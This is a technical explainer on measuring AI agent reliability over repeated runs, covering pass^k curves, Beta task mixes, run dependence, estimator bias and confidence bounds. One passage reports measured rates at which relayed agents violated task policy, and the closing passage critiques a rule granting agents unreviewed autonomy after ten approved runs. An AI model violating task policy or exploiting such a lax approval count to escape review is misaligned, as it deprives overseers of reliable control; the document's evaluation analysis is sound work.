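Reporting pass^k for many values of k gives a curve, which contains much more information than any one point on it. The average of the k-th power of a quantity is called its k-th moment, so pass^1, pass^2, pass^3 and so on are the moments of the task mix.

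The first two already separate two kinds of variation. The variance of p between tasks is

pass^2 − (pass^1)^2

For agent A this variance is 0.64 − 0.64 = 0, since all its tasks have the same success probability. For agent B it is 0.703 − 0.533 = 0.170, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.41. This is close to the maximum for an agent with B's average, because the tasks divide sharply into those B can do and those it can't.

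The other difference, pass^1 − pass^2, measures how much the result varies between runs of the same task. It is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single pass-or-fail grade on a fixed task. Twice this difference is the probability that two runs of a randomly chosen task end differently, which is 32% for agent A and 5.4% for agent B.

The two differences add up to m(1 − m), the total variance of one grade on a randomly chosen task, as in the decomposition that Milletarì and Kundu derive. Variation between tasks accounts for 86% of B's total, so knowing the task is almost enough to predict B's result, but it doesn't help at all in predicting A's.

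As k grows, p^k shrinks towards 0 on every task where p is below 1 and stays at 1 where p equals 1. The curve therefore levels off at the share of tasks with a success probability of exactly 1, which is 0 for A and 70% for B. pass@k instead approaches the share of tasks with any chance of success. Nobody can observe either limit directly, because a task with p = 0.9999 will pass a hundred runs in a row 99% of the time. You can, however, see whether the curve is nearly flat over some range of k. If it is nearly flat around k = 20, the tasks still contributing to it have failure rates well below one in twenty.

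The curve for pass^k also determines the curve for pass@k. For two runs, the relation is

pass@2 = 2 × pass^1 − pass^2

and for larger k there is a similar sum with alternating signs. So an evaluator who publishes pass^1 up to pass^10 has also published pass@1 up to pass@10, even if few readers will do the arithmetic. A single pair such as pass^1 and pass^10 leaves most of this out.

### The curve for a Beta distribution

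To see what shape to expect, it helps to assume a particular form for the task mix. Researchers often use the Beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) used it for the spread of failure probabilities over problems, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits it directly to counts of successes. Its density is

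p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b)

where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. The average of p is a/(a + b). If a and b are both large, the values of p cluster around that average. If both are below 1, they pile up near 0 and 1.

To find pass^k, multiply the density by p^k and integrate. The multiplication only changes the exponent of p from a − 1 to a + k − 1, so the integral is the same constant with a + k in place of a:

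pass^k = B(a + k, b) / B(a, b)

This can also be written as a product of k fractions:

pass^k = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

(Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use the same formula for a different purpose. Their Beta distribution expresses uncertainty about one unknown success probability, whereas here it describes real differences between tasks.)

The simplest case is a = b = 1, the uniform distribution, in which every value of p is equally common. The fractions are then 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and almost everything cancels:

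pass^k = 1/(k + 1)

An agent with this task mix succeeds on half of its runs and has a pass^10 of 1/11, or 9%. If every task had a success probability of 0.5, pass^10 would be 0.1%.

The curve declines slowly because these fractions rise. Each one is the probability that the next run succeeds, given that all previous runs of that task succeeded. For a single task with independent runs, this probability is always p. With this mix of tasks, it rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 even though the agent doesn't improve, because harder tasks tend to drop out of the group with a perfect record and those that remain have higher success probabilities. The same happens with any task mix in which p takes more than one value above zero, so the curve falls by a smaller proportion with each run, whereas an exponential curve falls by the same proportion every time.

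Four task mixes with the same pass^1 show how much the spread matters.

| Task mix | pass^1 | pass^5 | pass^10 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.7 on every task | 70% | 17% | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| Beta with a = 7, b = 3 (clustered around 0.7) | 70% | 23% | 8.7% | 2.3% |
| Beta with a = 0.7, b = 0.3 (piled up near 0 and 1) | 70% | 47% | 38% | 31% |
| p = 1 on 70% of tasks, 0 on the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

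For large k, the Beta curve is approximately a power law, a constant times k^(−b), so each doubling of k multiplies pass^k by about the same factor. With b = 0.3 that factor is about 0.81, so going from 10 runs to 20 lowers pass^k from 38% to 31%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derived the counterpart of this result for pass@k. On 128 mathematics problems, the chance that a model had not solved a given problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over problems followed a power law. They attributed the power law to a small group of problems with very low success probabilities, which stayed unsolved long after the others. They also proved that a power law in the density of p near 0 is sufficient for the average to follow a power law and, under mild conditions, necessary. *More Bang for the Buck*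 (2026) derives the same sufficient condition by a change of variable, so the result doesn't require a Beta distribution.

The same reasoning applies to pass^k with success and failure swapped. Tasks with p close to 1 matter most, because almost the only tasks with a perfect record after k runs are those with failure rates of around 1/k or less. How quickly the curve falls depends on how many such tasks there are. If there are none, it falls exponentially. For example, an agent whose success probability never exceeds 0.95 on any task cannot have a pass^k above 0.95^k. Schaeffer and colleagues found a counterpart in attempts to get models to answer harmful requests. Llama 3 8B answered every such request within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no group of requests on which the attacks kept failing, and their average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

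The desktop agent running on GPT-5 provides a rough test of the Beta form. A Beta distribution with a ≈ 0.28 and b ≈ 0.21 reproduces both its pass^1 of 57.6% and its pass^3 of 45.4%. For ten runs, the formula then gives a pass^10 of 35% and a pass@10 of 79%, close to the figures of about 36% and 78% that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report. Raising pass^1 to the tenth power would have given a pass^10 of 0.4%. Because a and b are both below 1, the distribution describes an agent that nearly always succeeds on many tasks and nearly always fails on many others.

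Other benchmarks provide some support too. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found that repeated evaluations often vary more than simple coin-toss sampling predicts, particularly for agents. Adding a Beta-distributed spread to a model of agent ability and task difficulty markedly improved the model's fit to results on Toolathlon, a test of tool-using agents, and on a set of competition mathematics problems.

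However, a good fit to a few runs doesn't guarantee a good forecast for many. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that n runs per task determine the first n moments of the task mix and, in general, nothing beyond them, however many tasks there are. For example, with three runs per task, a quarter of the tasks in the uniform mix will show no successes, a quarter one, a quarter two and a quarter three. The same is true of a mix in which half the tasks have p ≈ 0.211 and the other half p ≈ 0.789, so adding more tasks would not distinguish the two mixes. Yet pass^20 is 4.8% for the uniform mix and 0.4% for the other, which has no tasks near p = 1, so its pass^k eventually falls exponentially. Singh and Singh construct a pair of this kind that matches even at 64 runs per task.

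They also give a case where the Beta form fails on real data. Llama 3 70B solved each of 126 school mathematics problems on more than a fifth of its attempts, but solved the 127th only 13 times in 10,000. A Beta distribution is smooth, so it cannot represent a single problem so far from the rest. When fitted to the results that 64 attempts per problem would give, it gave a failure rate after 1,000 attempts that was about 200 times too low. For pass^k, a smooth curve fitted to a few runs could similarly miss a small group of tasks that the agent almost never fails, if their success rates are well above those of the other tasks. At large k, that group would supply nearly all of the score.

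## Dependent runs and what counts as a repeat

The formula R_k = p^k applies when runs of a task are independent. If the runs share something, such as a server or a database, the chance that all of them succeed can be far above or below p^k, even though each run on its own succeeds with probability p.

### The limits under any dependence

Suppose a shop processes refunds on ten servers, one of which is broken. The agent makes no mistakes, so a run fails only if it reaches the broken server, and p is 0.9. R_8 then depends only on how the shop assigns runs to servers.

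| How eight runs reach the servers | R_8 |
|---|---|
| One server, picked at random, handles all eight | 0.9 |
| Each run gets its own random pick | 0.43 |
| The runs take the servers in turn, from a random starting point | 0.2 |

When the eight runs are assigned to servers in rotation, each uses a different server, so all eight succeed only if the broken server is one of the two that aren't used.

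No other arrangement could give a higher value than 0.9 or a lower one than 0.2. If each run succeeds with probability p, then whatever the runs share,

max(0, 1 − k(1 − p)) ≤ R_k ≤ p

The upper limit holds because k runs cannot all succeed more often than the first one does. The lower limit holds because the chance of at least one failure is at most k(1 − p), the sum of the runs' failure probabilities. It equals that sum only if two runs never fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the limits for runs with different success probabilities. The lower limit is then the sum of the success probabilities minus (k − 1), or zero if that is negative, and the upper limit is the smallest of those probabilities. The paper also proves that neither limit can be improved without further information.

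They consider the lower limit too weak to be useful in many cases, since it is zero whenever the average success probability is at most 1 − 1/k, which is 0.875 for eight runs. For a very reliable agent, though, the lower limit is close to the value for independent runs. An R_8 of 90% requires a p of 0.9869 if the runs are independent, and a p of 0.9875 guarantees it under any dependence. The rule of thumb from the previous section, a failure rate of (1 − R_k)/k per run, is therefore strict enough however the runs depend on each other.

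### A fault that lasts all day

Shared conditions usually push runs in the same direction. Suppose the refund system has a fault on one day in ten, which lasts all day. The agent succeeds on 98% of runs on a normal day and 18% on a day with the fault, so p is again 0.9. If eight runs all take place on one randomly chosen day,

R_8 = 0.9 × 0.98^8 + 0.1 × 0.18^8 ≈ 0.77

compared with 0.43 for independent runs. The chance that all eight fail also rises, from one in 100 million to about 2%. Successes and failures cluster: after a success, the next run that day succeeds 96% of the time, and after a failure only 32% of the time. Trying again later the same day is therefore much less useful than independence would suggest.

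*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves the general result. If the runs share a hidden condition ξ, and are independent once ξ is known, then

R_k = E[p(ξ)^k] ≥ p^k

where p(ξ) is the success probability under that condition and p is its average. This is Jensen's inequality again, with conditions in place of tasks. For two or more runs, the two sides are equal only if the condition makes no difference to the success probability.

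R_8 can rise while the failure rate stays at one refund in ten, because the failures fall on fewer days. That is an improvement if the shop wants as many days as possible without a mistake, but not if it cares about how many customers don't get their money.

It also makes testing harder. An evaluator who does every run in one afternoon will probably pick a normal day and conclude that p is about 0.98 and R_8 about 0.85. More runs that afternoon would only make the estimate of 0.98 more precise. The evaluator has to spread the runs over many days to find the fault.

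As a quick check for hidden conditions, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests seeing whether the measured pass^k is well above the k-th power of the average success rate. However, differences between tasks produce the same gap even if every run is independent. Comparing one task's success rates on different days would be a better check.

### Exchangeable runs

Runs are exchangeable if reordering a sequence of results never changes its probability. For example, two successes followed by a failure must be as likely as a failure followed by two successes. Independent runs with the same p are exchangeable, and so are the eight runs that share a day, since the fault affects all eight equally.

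De Finetti's theorem describes every exchangeable sequence of successes and failures that could go on forever. Such a sequence behaves as if someone first drew a success probability θ at random and then made independent runs that all had this probability. In symbols, the probability of a particular series of n results, c of them successes, is

Pr(r_1, …, r_n) = ∫ θ^c × (1 − θ)^(n−c) dF(θ), from 0 to 1

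where F is the distribution of θ. In the example of the day-long fault, F puts a weight of 0.9 on 0.98 and a weight of 0.1 on 0.18. Setting n and c both to k gives the probability that all k runs succeed:

R_k = ∫ θ^k dF(θ), from 0 to 1

So R_k is at least p^k for any sequence of this kind, whether or not anyone can identify the shared condition.

The shop that rotates its runs among servers shows why the theorem needs a sequence that could go on forever. Its eight results are exchangeable, because the single failure is equally likely to be in any position, but R_8 is still below p^8. The results can't stay exchangeable past ten runs, because the eleventh run goes back to the first server.

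### How runs come to depend on each other

| What the runs share | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover database rows or files | The first run's refund is still on record | Later runs start from a different state |
| Cached tool results | A lookup returns an order's old status | Later runs repeat an early error |
| Agent memory | Notes from one run go into the next run's prompt | Later runs get better or worse |
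| A provider outage | The model's server returns errors for an hour | Failures cluster |
| A model update | The provider replaces the model after the tenth run | The success probability changes partway through |

When leftovers, caches or memory persist between runs, an earlier run influences a later one, so the order matters and the runs are no longer exchangeable. The runs also stop being exchangeable if the model changes at a known point. An outage affects all the runs in progress, although no run influences another.

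*agent-risk* (2026) measures how a workspace already used by one agent affects the next. One agent worked on a task for up to seven steps, and a second agent continued in the same workspace for up to eight more. The second agent violated the task's policy in 11.5% of 1,600 relays, compared with 17.8% when it began the same tasks from a clean start. Starting it from a saved copy of the first agent's workspace gave nearly the same rate as the relay, so the contents of the workspace account for the difference. Both agents violated the policy in 8.5% of relays, whereas the expected rate would be about 2% if their violations were independent. Some of that excess may be due to tasks that make any agent more likely to violate the policy.

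Memory of earlier runs can make an agent more or less reliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran desktop agents several times on each task, had a language model write a plan based on what had gone right and wrong, and gave the agents this plan for the next set of runs. The share of tasks that GPT-5 completed on all three runs rose from 57.6% to 61.8%, and to 65.1% after a second round. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share fell from 67.3% to 63.2%, then rose to 66.2%. An evaluator who let such plans build up during a test would be measuring an agent that changes from run to run.

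Thinkingbox, the set of simulated business workflows, prevents this kind of carry-over. Besides resetting the database, Li and colleagues give each attempt its own tool session, environment and conversation, even when many attempts run at once.

If the refund from the first attempt were still in the database, a second agent could process the return correctly and fail for creating a duplicate, while an agent that did nothing could pass. Li and colleagues warn that shared state would also corrupt training, because they use the same grades as rewards.

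Resetting the database doesn't affect the model provider, which all the attempts share. Thinkingbox retries a request up to five times after certain temporary server errors, which should be enough for a brief fault. But an unresolved error counts as a failure, so a long outage would fail every attempt it reached. Li and colleagues' formula for pass^k assumes that attempts are independent. Isolating the attempts makes this plausible for everything in the test environment, but less so for the hosted models.

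### What counts as the same task

In the earlier example of an agent that submits a web form, a pop-up appears with probability 0.2, and the agent then loses the form a quarter of the time. With a fresh chance of a pop-up in every run, R_8 is 0.66. If the website instead makes one draw and keeps the result for all eight runs,

R_8 = 0.8 × 1^8 + 0.2 × 0.75^8 ≈ 0.82

although p is still 0.95.

You could also treat the form with the pop-up and the form without it as two tasks. The agent's success probability is 0.75 with the pop-up and 1 without it, so its R_8 is 0.10 with the pop-up and 1 without it. If the version without the pop-up makes up 80% of the task mix, pass^8 is again 0.82. The arithmetic is the same either way, so we can't use it to decide whether the pop-up is a condition that the runs share or part of the task.

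The evaluator should decide what counts as a repeat based on how the agent will be used. The conditions that vary between runs should be the same ones that will vary between uses. If the pop-up is an advertisement that the website chooses anew on each visit, the relevant figure is 0.66. If it is a notice that the website always shows to visitors from certain countries, the cases with and without it are separate tasks, and a company in one of those countries should expect an R_8 of 0.10.

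By this standard, repeats of a customer-service task need not be identical conversations. The simulated customer in Thinkingbox words its replies differently across the 20 attempts at a task, and Li and colleagues say that their results therefore measure success over a range of conversations. This variation is a strength of the test because real customers vary too.

The model version, harness, tools, instruction, step limit and grader should normally stay fixed. So should the computing resources, which are easy to forget. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the gap between the set-ups with the most and the fewest resources was six percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line. An evaluator who moved to a larger machine halfway through would be mixing two success probabilities. (Changing such conditions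 on purpose is a different kind of test, which measures robustness.)

Few real jobs repeat exactly. A weekly sales report uses new figures each time, so under the formal definition each report is a new task. Calling the reports repeats assumes that the new figures have little effect on the agent's chance of success. That is reasonable for routine reports but would be wrong if the end-of-year report were much harder.

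### Repeats, streams of tasks and steps

People often raise a probability to the power k to calculate the chance of success on k repeats of one task, k different tasks in a row, or k steps within one run. These are different events with different probabilities. The table reuses the two-task example from Milletarì and Kundu, in which a hard task (success probability 0.2) comes up 75% of the time and an easy one (0.8) comes up 25%. The runs are independent and k is 4.

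| Event | Formula | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| k repeats of one task, picked at random | average of p(x)^k, which is pass^k | 10.4% | Will a recurring job go right every time? |
| k tasks, each picked at random | (pass^1)^k | 1.5% | Will the next k customers all get the right result? |
| k tasks from a known list | p(x_1) × … × p(x_k) | 0.64% (three hard tasks and one easy one) | Will the agent get through today's list? |
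| k steps within one run | q_1 × … × q_k | 81% (if each q is 0.95) | Will the agent finish one job without a wrong step? |

The known list does worse than the random picks even though its average success probability is also 0.35. This is true of any list whose tasks differ in difficulty, because the product of n unequal probabilities is smaller than their average raised to the nth power.

Repeats do best because runs of the same task tend to have the same result. The agent in this example succeeds on 35% of first runs, but after a success on an unknown task, its chance of succeeding again on that task is 54%. On a newly picked task, its chance would still be 35%. As Milletarì and Kundu explain, runs of the same task are correlated when the task is picked at random, even if they are independent once you know the task.

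In the formula for steps, q_j is the probability that step j goes right if all the earlier steps did. Multiplying these gives the probability of a run without a wrong step. If any wrong step ruins the run, this product is already p, the agent's success rate on the whole task, so it would be a mistake to raise p to the power of the number of steps. For example, a job with 20 steps that each go right 99% of the time has a p of 0.99^20, or about 0.82. Five independent runs contain 100 steps, so R_5 is 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

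*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that independence assumptions are less credible for agents because each step influences the next. This is a good reason to be careful when multiplying the success rates of steps, but a weaker objection to multiplying the success rates of runs. Separate runs can still be independent if nothing carries over between them, even when the steps within each run depend strongly on each other.

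Bhardwaj and colleagues found evidence of strong dependence within a job. In their experiment with 18,000 assignments, one agent handed its work to a second. When both agents used the same Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the assignments on which at least one failed. Hard assignments probably account for some of this overlap, but it shrank when the second agent used a different model. The probability that two stages both succeed is the product of their success rates plus the covariance of their results. Here the covariance is positive, so the product alone underestimates reliability when both stages must succeed. If the second agent is a backup, multiplying the failure rates overestimates reliability, because both agents fail together more often than that product suggests.

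The formula for steps also assumes that an agent never recovers from a wrong step, whereas many agents can repeat a failed search and carry on. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* allows for recovery by modelling a run as a series of moves between states that ends in success or permanent failure. In the simplest case, each step completes the job with probability s, ruins it with probability f and otherwise leaves the agent still working. The probability of success within d steps is then

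s/(s + f) × (1 − (1 − s − f)^d)

With s = 0.19 and f = 0.01, the probability is 79% for 8 steps and 94% for 20, and it can never exceed 95%. Here it rises with d because d is the most steps the agent may take, and a higher limit gives the agent more time to finish.

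## Estimating repeated-run reliability from a limited number of runs

An evaluator has to estimate an agent's success probability p from the results of a limited number of runs. If the agent attempts one task n times, with a clean reset before each run, and succeeds c times, the obvious estimate of p is c/n. R_k, the probability that k future runs all succeed, is harder to estimate because raising p to the power k magnifies any error in the estimate of p. For example, if the evaluator estimates p as 0.8 when it is actually 0.9, the calculated R_8 will be 0.17 instead of 0.43.

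### Counting groups of k runs

If you choose k of the n runs before looking at the results, the probability that they all succeed is R_k. Scoring that group 1 if they all succeed and 0 otherwise therefore gives an estimate of R_k that is correct on average. Averaging this score over every possible group of k runs is better because it uses all n runs.

There are C(n,k) such groups, where C(n,k), read "n choose k", is the number of ways to pick k things from n. A group contains no failure if all its members come from the c successes, and there are C(c,k) groups of that kind. The average is therefore

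estimate of R_k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

With four successes in five runs and k = 2, six of the ten pairs of runs contain no failure, so the estimate is 0.6. If the number of successes, c, is smaller than k, every group of k runs contains a failure and the estimate is 0.

This estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many evaluations equals R_k. The groups overlap, so their results are not independent, but the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the parts are dependent. The estimate is unbiased as long as every group of k runs has the same chance of succeeding, which is also true of exchangeable runs. In the earlier example of a refund system with a fault that lasts all day, R_8 was 0.77 for runs on one randomly chosen day. If each evaluation takes place on a randomly chosen day, the estimates will average 0.77, although most will be higher because most days are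 normal.

### The plug-in estimate and its bias

The simpler method is to put the observed success rate into the formula for independent runs, which gives the plug-in estimate (c/n)^k. An online guide, *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), presents this as the formula for pass^k, although it calculates pass@k by counting groups of runs. Its example is a flight-rebooking agent that succeeds in 70 of 100 runs. The plug-in estimate of R_3 is 0.343 and the unbiased estimate is 0.339, so the choice of method hardly matters here. With seven successes in ten runs, the plug-in estimate would still be 0.343, but the unbiased estimate would be 0.292.

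The plug-in estimate of reliability, (c/n)^k, is only an estimate, because c/n varies between evaluations of the same agent. On average it is too high. Milletarì and Kundu explain why by comparing two ways of drawing from the observed runs. The unbiased estimate is the probability of drawing k successes without replacement. The plug-in estimate is the probability of drawing k successes with replacement, which allows the same run to be drawn more than once. A successful run that is drawn again always counts as another success, whereas a new run could fail.

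For k = 2, the average of the plug-in estimate is

p² + p(1 − p)/n

The second term is the bias, which equals the variance of c/n and shrinks as n grows. For larger k, let D be the number of different runs among the k draws. The draws are all successes with probability p^D, so the expected value of the plug-in estimate is the average of p^D over the possible values of D. Since D is often less than k and never more, this average is above p^k whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1.

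The bias is largest when n is small. Suppose p is 0.8 and an evaluator runs the agent five times to estimate R_5, whose true value is 0.8^5 ≈ 0.328.

| Successes in five runs | Probability | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.8% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 41.0% | 0 | 0.328 |
| 3 | 20.5% | 0 | 0.078 |
| 2 or fewer | 5.8% | 0 | 0.010 or less |
| Average | | 0.328 | 0.478 |

After four successes, the plug-in estimate happens to be exactly right. The bias comes mainly from the top row, where both estimates are 1. That row covers a third of evaluations, so the plug-in estimate would have to be near 0 in all the others for its average to be correct.

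For pass@k, the same mechanism biases the estimate in the opposite direction. *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4* (Lee, 2025) gives an example with three successes in ten samples and k = 5. The plug-in estimate of the chance of at least one success is 83.2%, and the unbiased estimate is 91.7%. The plug-in estimate is lower because drawing with replacement overestimates the chance that all five fail. The quantity of interest is the result of k new samples, and the existing ten serve only to estimate it. Lee instead attributes the error to evaluators picking their k samples from a finite pool.

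### Why an unbiased estimate can be far from the truth

With five runs and k = 5, the unbiased estimate can only be 0 or 1, and neither is close to 0.328. For a given n and k, C(c,k)/C(n,k) is the only function of the number of successes c whose average is p^k for every p, so an evaluator who wants a more sensible estimate from five runs has to accept some bias.

People can easily misread such an estimate as a forecast. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, a framework that tests agents on simulated users with different personalities, give the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials. They calculate pass^8 as 2.2% and take this to be the chance that eight users in a row will all have a good experience. The arithmetic is right, since C(8,8)/C(10,8) is 1/45. To test the interpretation, suppose that the agent's success probability really is 0.8. The chance of eight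 successes in a row is then 0.8^8, or 16.8%. An evaluator who repeated the ten-run test many times would get these estimates of it:

| Successes in ten runs | Probability | Unbiased estimate of R_8 | Plug-in estimate of R_8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 26.8% | 0.200 | 0.430 |
| 8 | 30.2% | 0.022 | 0.168 |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0 | 0.058 or less |

The unbiased estimates average 0.168, the correct value, but nearly two thirds of that average comes from the one evaluation in nine that has no failures. In most evaluations the estimate is 0.022 or 0. The 2.2% is the share of possible selections of eight runs from the ten observed that leave out both failures, which is 1 in 45. It would also be the chance of eight future successes if p were 0.62. That value of p is possible, but an agent with p = 0.8 is about twice as likely as one with p = 0.62 to succeed exactly eight times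 in ten. The 2.2% is therefore a poor forecast and 16.8% is a better one, although ten runs are too few to be confident of either.

Agarwal and colleagues ran a customer-support agent 16 times with each of several customer personalities and found that pass^8 for checking refund eligibility ranged from 0.23 to 0.50. Those values correspond to 14 and 15 successes in 16 runs. Because a single extra failure accounts for the whole range, it is not evidence that the agent serves some personalities less reliably than others.

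Which estimate has the smaller typical error (the square root of the average squared error) depends on p. In the five-run example with p = 0.8, the typical error is 0.41 for the plug-in estimate and 0.47 for the unbiased estimate. With p = 0.5, it is 0.21 for the plug-in estimate and 0.17 for the unbiased estimate. Unbiasedness is most useful when an evaluator averages over many tasks, because errors in opposite directions then tend to cancel, while the plug-in estimate's bias remains however many tasks there are. For a single task, unbiasedness is a weak reason to prefer an estimate, especially if k is close to n.

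### The exact variance

How far the unbiased estimate varies from one evaluation to the next depends on how much the groups overlap. The variance of an average is the average covariance over all pairs of its parts, including each part paired with itself. Here the parts are groups of k runs. Two groups that share r runs contain 2k − r different runs between them, so both groups succeed with probability p^(2k−r). If they were independent, the probability would be p^(2k). The covariance is the difference, and averaging it over all pairs of groups gives the formula that Milletarì and Kundu derive:

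Variance = Σ [C(k,r) × C(n−k, k−r) / C(n,k)] × (p^(2k−r) − p^(2k)), for r from 1 to k

The part in square brackets is the probability that two randomly chosen groups share exactly r runs, and it is zero for impossible overlaps. Pairs of groups that share no runs add nothing, because their results are independent.

When n = k, there is only one group, and it shares all k runs with itself. The sum then has a single term,

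p^k − p^(2k) = p^k × (1 − p^k)

This is the variance of a coin toss that lands heads with probability p^k, as expected for an estimate that is either 0 or 1. When k = 1, the formula reduces to p(1 − p)/n, the variance of the ordinary success rate.

The standard error is the square root of the variance and gives the typical distance between the unbiased estimate and the true value. For p = 0.8 and k = 5, where the true value is 0.328, the standard error falls slowly as the number of runs increases.

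| Runs | Average of the plug-in estimate | Standard error of the unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.478 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.406 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.368 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.336 | 0.08 |

The number of runs matters more than the choice of formula. With 20 runs, the plug-in estimate is too high by 0.04 on average, but the unbiased estimate is typically off by 0.19 through chance alone.

Evaluators don't know p, so they usually substitute c/n for it in the variance formula. This is misleading when every run succeeds, because c/n is then 1 and the calculated standard error is zero, however few runs there were. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, this result does not establish that the true probability is 1.

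### Why no unbiased estimate exists for more runs than you have

The formula C(c,k)/C(n,k) is undefined when k is larger than n, because there are no groups of k runs to count, and no other formula can replace it. The software library scorio, which calculates it, returns an error in that case.

To see this, take any rule T that turns the results of n runs into an estimate. A particular sequence of results with c successes has probability p^c × (1 − p)^(n−c). The average value of the estimate is therefore

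Σ T(sequence) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n−c), over all 2^n sequences

Multiplying this out gives a polynomial in p of degree at most n. For the estimate to be unbiased, this polynomial must equal p^k for every p between 0 and 1. The difference between the two would then be a polynomial of degree k with infinitely many zeros. But a polynomial of degree k has at most k zeros, so no rule gives an unbiased estimate.

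The simplest case is n = 1 and k = 2. A rule based on one run gives one value after a success and another after a failure, so its average is a linear function of p and cannot equal p² for every p.

An evaluator can save money by stopping a group of k runs at the first failure, because the group can no longer succeed. But the plan must still allow for all k runs. The proof applies to any plan with a maximum of n runs, regardless of when it stops.

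The result rules out only unbiased estimates. If the runs are independent, p determines R_k for every k, and you can calculate (c/n)^k for k = 200 from 20 runs. Singh and Singh similarly note that their limit on forecasting beyond n runs applies to a pool of tasks with unknown success probabilities, whereas the distribution of results on one identified task determines that task's p.

What the calculation adds is an assumption that the success probability stays the same and the runs stay independent for all 200. Without independence, much less follows. Suppose the runs are exchangeable and could go on forever, so that they may share a hidden condition. Singh and Singh prove limits on the chance that k attempts all fail, and exchanging success and failure in their argument gives, for k of at least n,

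R_n^(k/n) ≤ R_k ≤ R_n

If R_5 is 0.6, R_20 can be anywhere from 0.6^4 ≈ 0.13, if runs are independent, to 0.6, if the hidden condition makes the agent either always succeed or always fail. Five-run tests alone cannot show where R_20 falls in this range.

Other methods extrapolate by making assumptions about how tasks resemble each other. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues use results from the rest of a benchmark to inform the estimate for a task with few runs. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* criticizes the standard ways of fitting curves to such data because they rely on approximations that fail when samples are few. Better fitting helps, but the forecast still depends on the assumed model. Milletarì and Kundu discuss Dewasurendra's *Extrapolation Is an Assumption* (2026) as work on the limits of forecasting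 pass@k.

### A range for the success probability

For one task, a range is more informative than a single estimate. Because p^k rises with p, an evaluator can get a range for p^k by finding a range for p and raising both ends to the power k. This works for any k if the runs are independent.

The standard exact method is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its lower end is the value of p at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a small chance, such as 5%, and its upper end is the value at which a result at least as bad would have the same chance. For eight successes in ten runs, this gives a 90% interval for p from 0.49 to 0.96. The corresponding range for R_8 is from 0.3% to 74%, which includes both 2.2% and 16.8%.

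Often only the lower end of the interval matters. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for detecting when a change has made an agent worse, passes an agent only if the lower end is at or above the required success rate. An agent whose true success probability is below that rate can then pass only if the whole interval lies above its true probability, and the method limits how often this happens.

Each failure increases the number of runs needed to show that an agent meets a reliability requirement. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying policies trained by reinforcement learning, calculates how many runs an evaluator needs to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%.

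| Failures observed | Runs needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |

Even with three failures in 132 runs, the observed failure rate must be less than half the permitted rate. The number of runs needed rises steeply as the two rates get closer.

### When every run succeeds

If an agent succeeds in all n runs, both estimates of R_k are 1 for every k up to n. The lower bound is more useful. An agent with success probability p has a perfect record with probability p^n, and the 95% lower bound is the value of p at which this equals 0.05:

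p_L = 0.05^(1/n)

Ten successes in ten runs show, with 95% confidence, only that the probability of success on a single run, p, is at least 0.74. If p were any lower, a perfect record would have had less than a 5% chance. To show that p is at least 0.99, an evaluator needs 299 runs without a failure, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99^n is below 0.05. For large n, the highest failure rate consistent with a perfect record at this confidence level is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

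The bound for repeated runs follows at once. Raising p_L to the power n gives

R_n ≥ p_L^n = 0.05

whatever n is. After 10 clean runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the chance of another 10 is at least 5%. After 10,000 clean runs, the same is true of another 10,000, and no stronger statement is possible at that level of confidence. A perfect record supports a high figure only for a number of future runs much smaller than n, because the bound for k runs is

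R_k ≥ 0.05^(k/n)

n must be about 4.3 times k for this bound to reach 50%, and about 28 times k for it to reach 90%. Showing that an agent has at least a 90% chance of succeeding ten times in a row therefore takes 285 runs without a failure.

An agent that only just meets the standard, with p = 0.99, has about a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. Even an agent with p = 0.999 has only a 74% chance. An evaluator who wants good agents to pass has to plan for more runs and permit a few failures.

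The evaluator must also fix the number of runs in advance and count all of them. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a rule that lets an agent act without human approval after ten clean approvals in a row, with the count returning to zero after a rejection. An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs needs only about 19 runs on average to get ten successes in a row. Because it will certainly reach ten eventually, the evaluator learns little about its failure rate from the fact that it did.

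A second problem with this rule is that a human has approved every run in the count. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* argues that if the reviewer was catching the agent's bad proposals, a clean record is evidence about the reviewer, not the agent. The count measures failures under review, but the agent will work without review afterwards. Even at a failure rate of 0.5%, which takes 598 clean runs to show, an agent has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 unattended actions.

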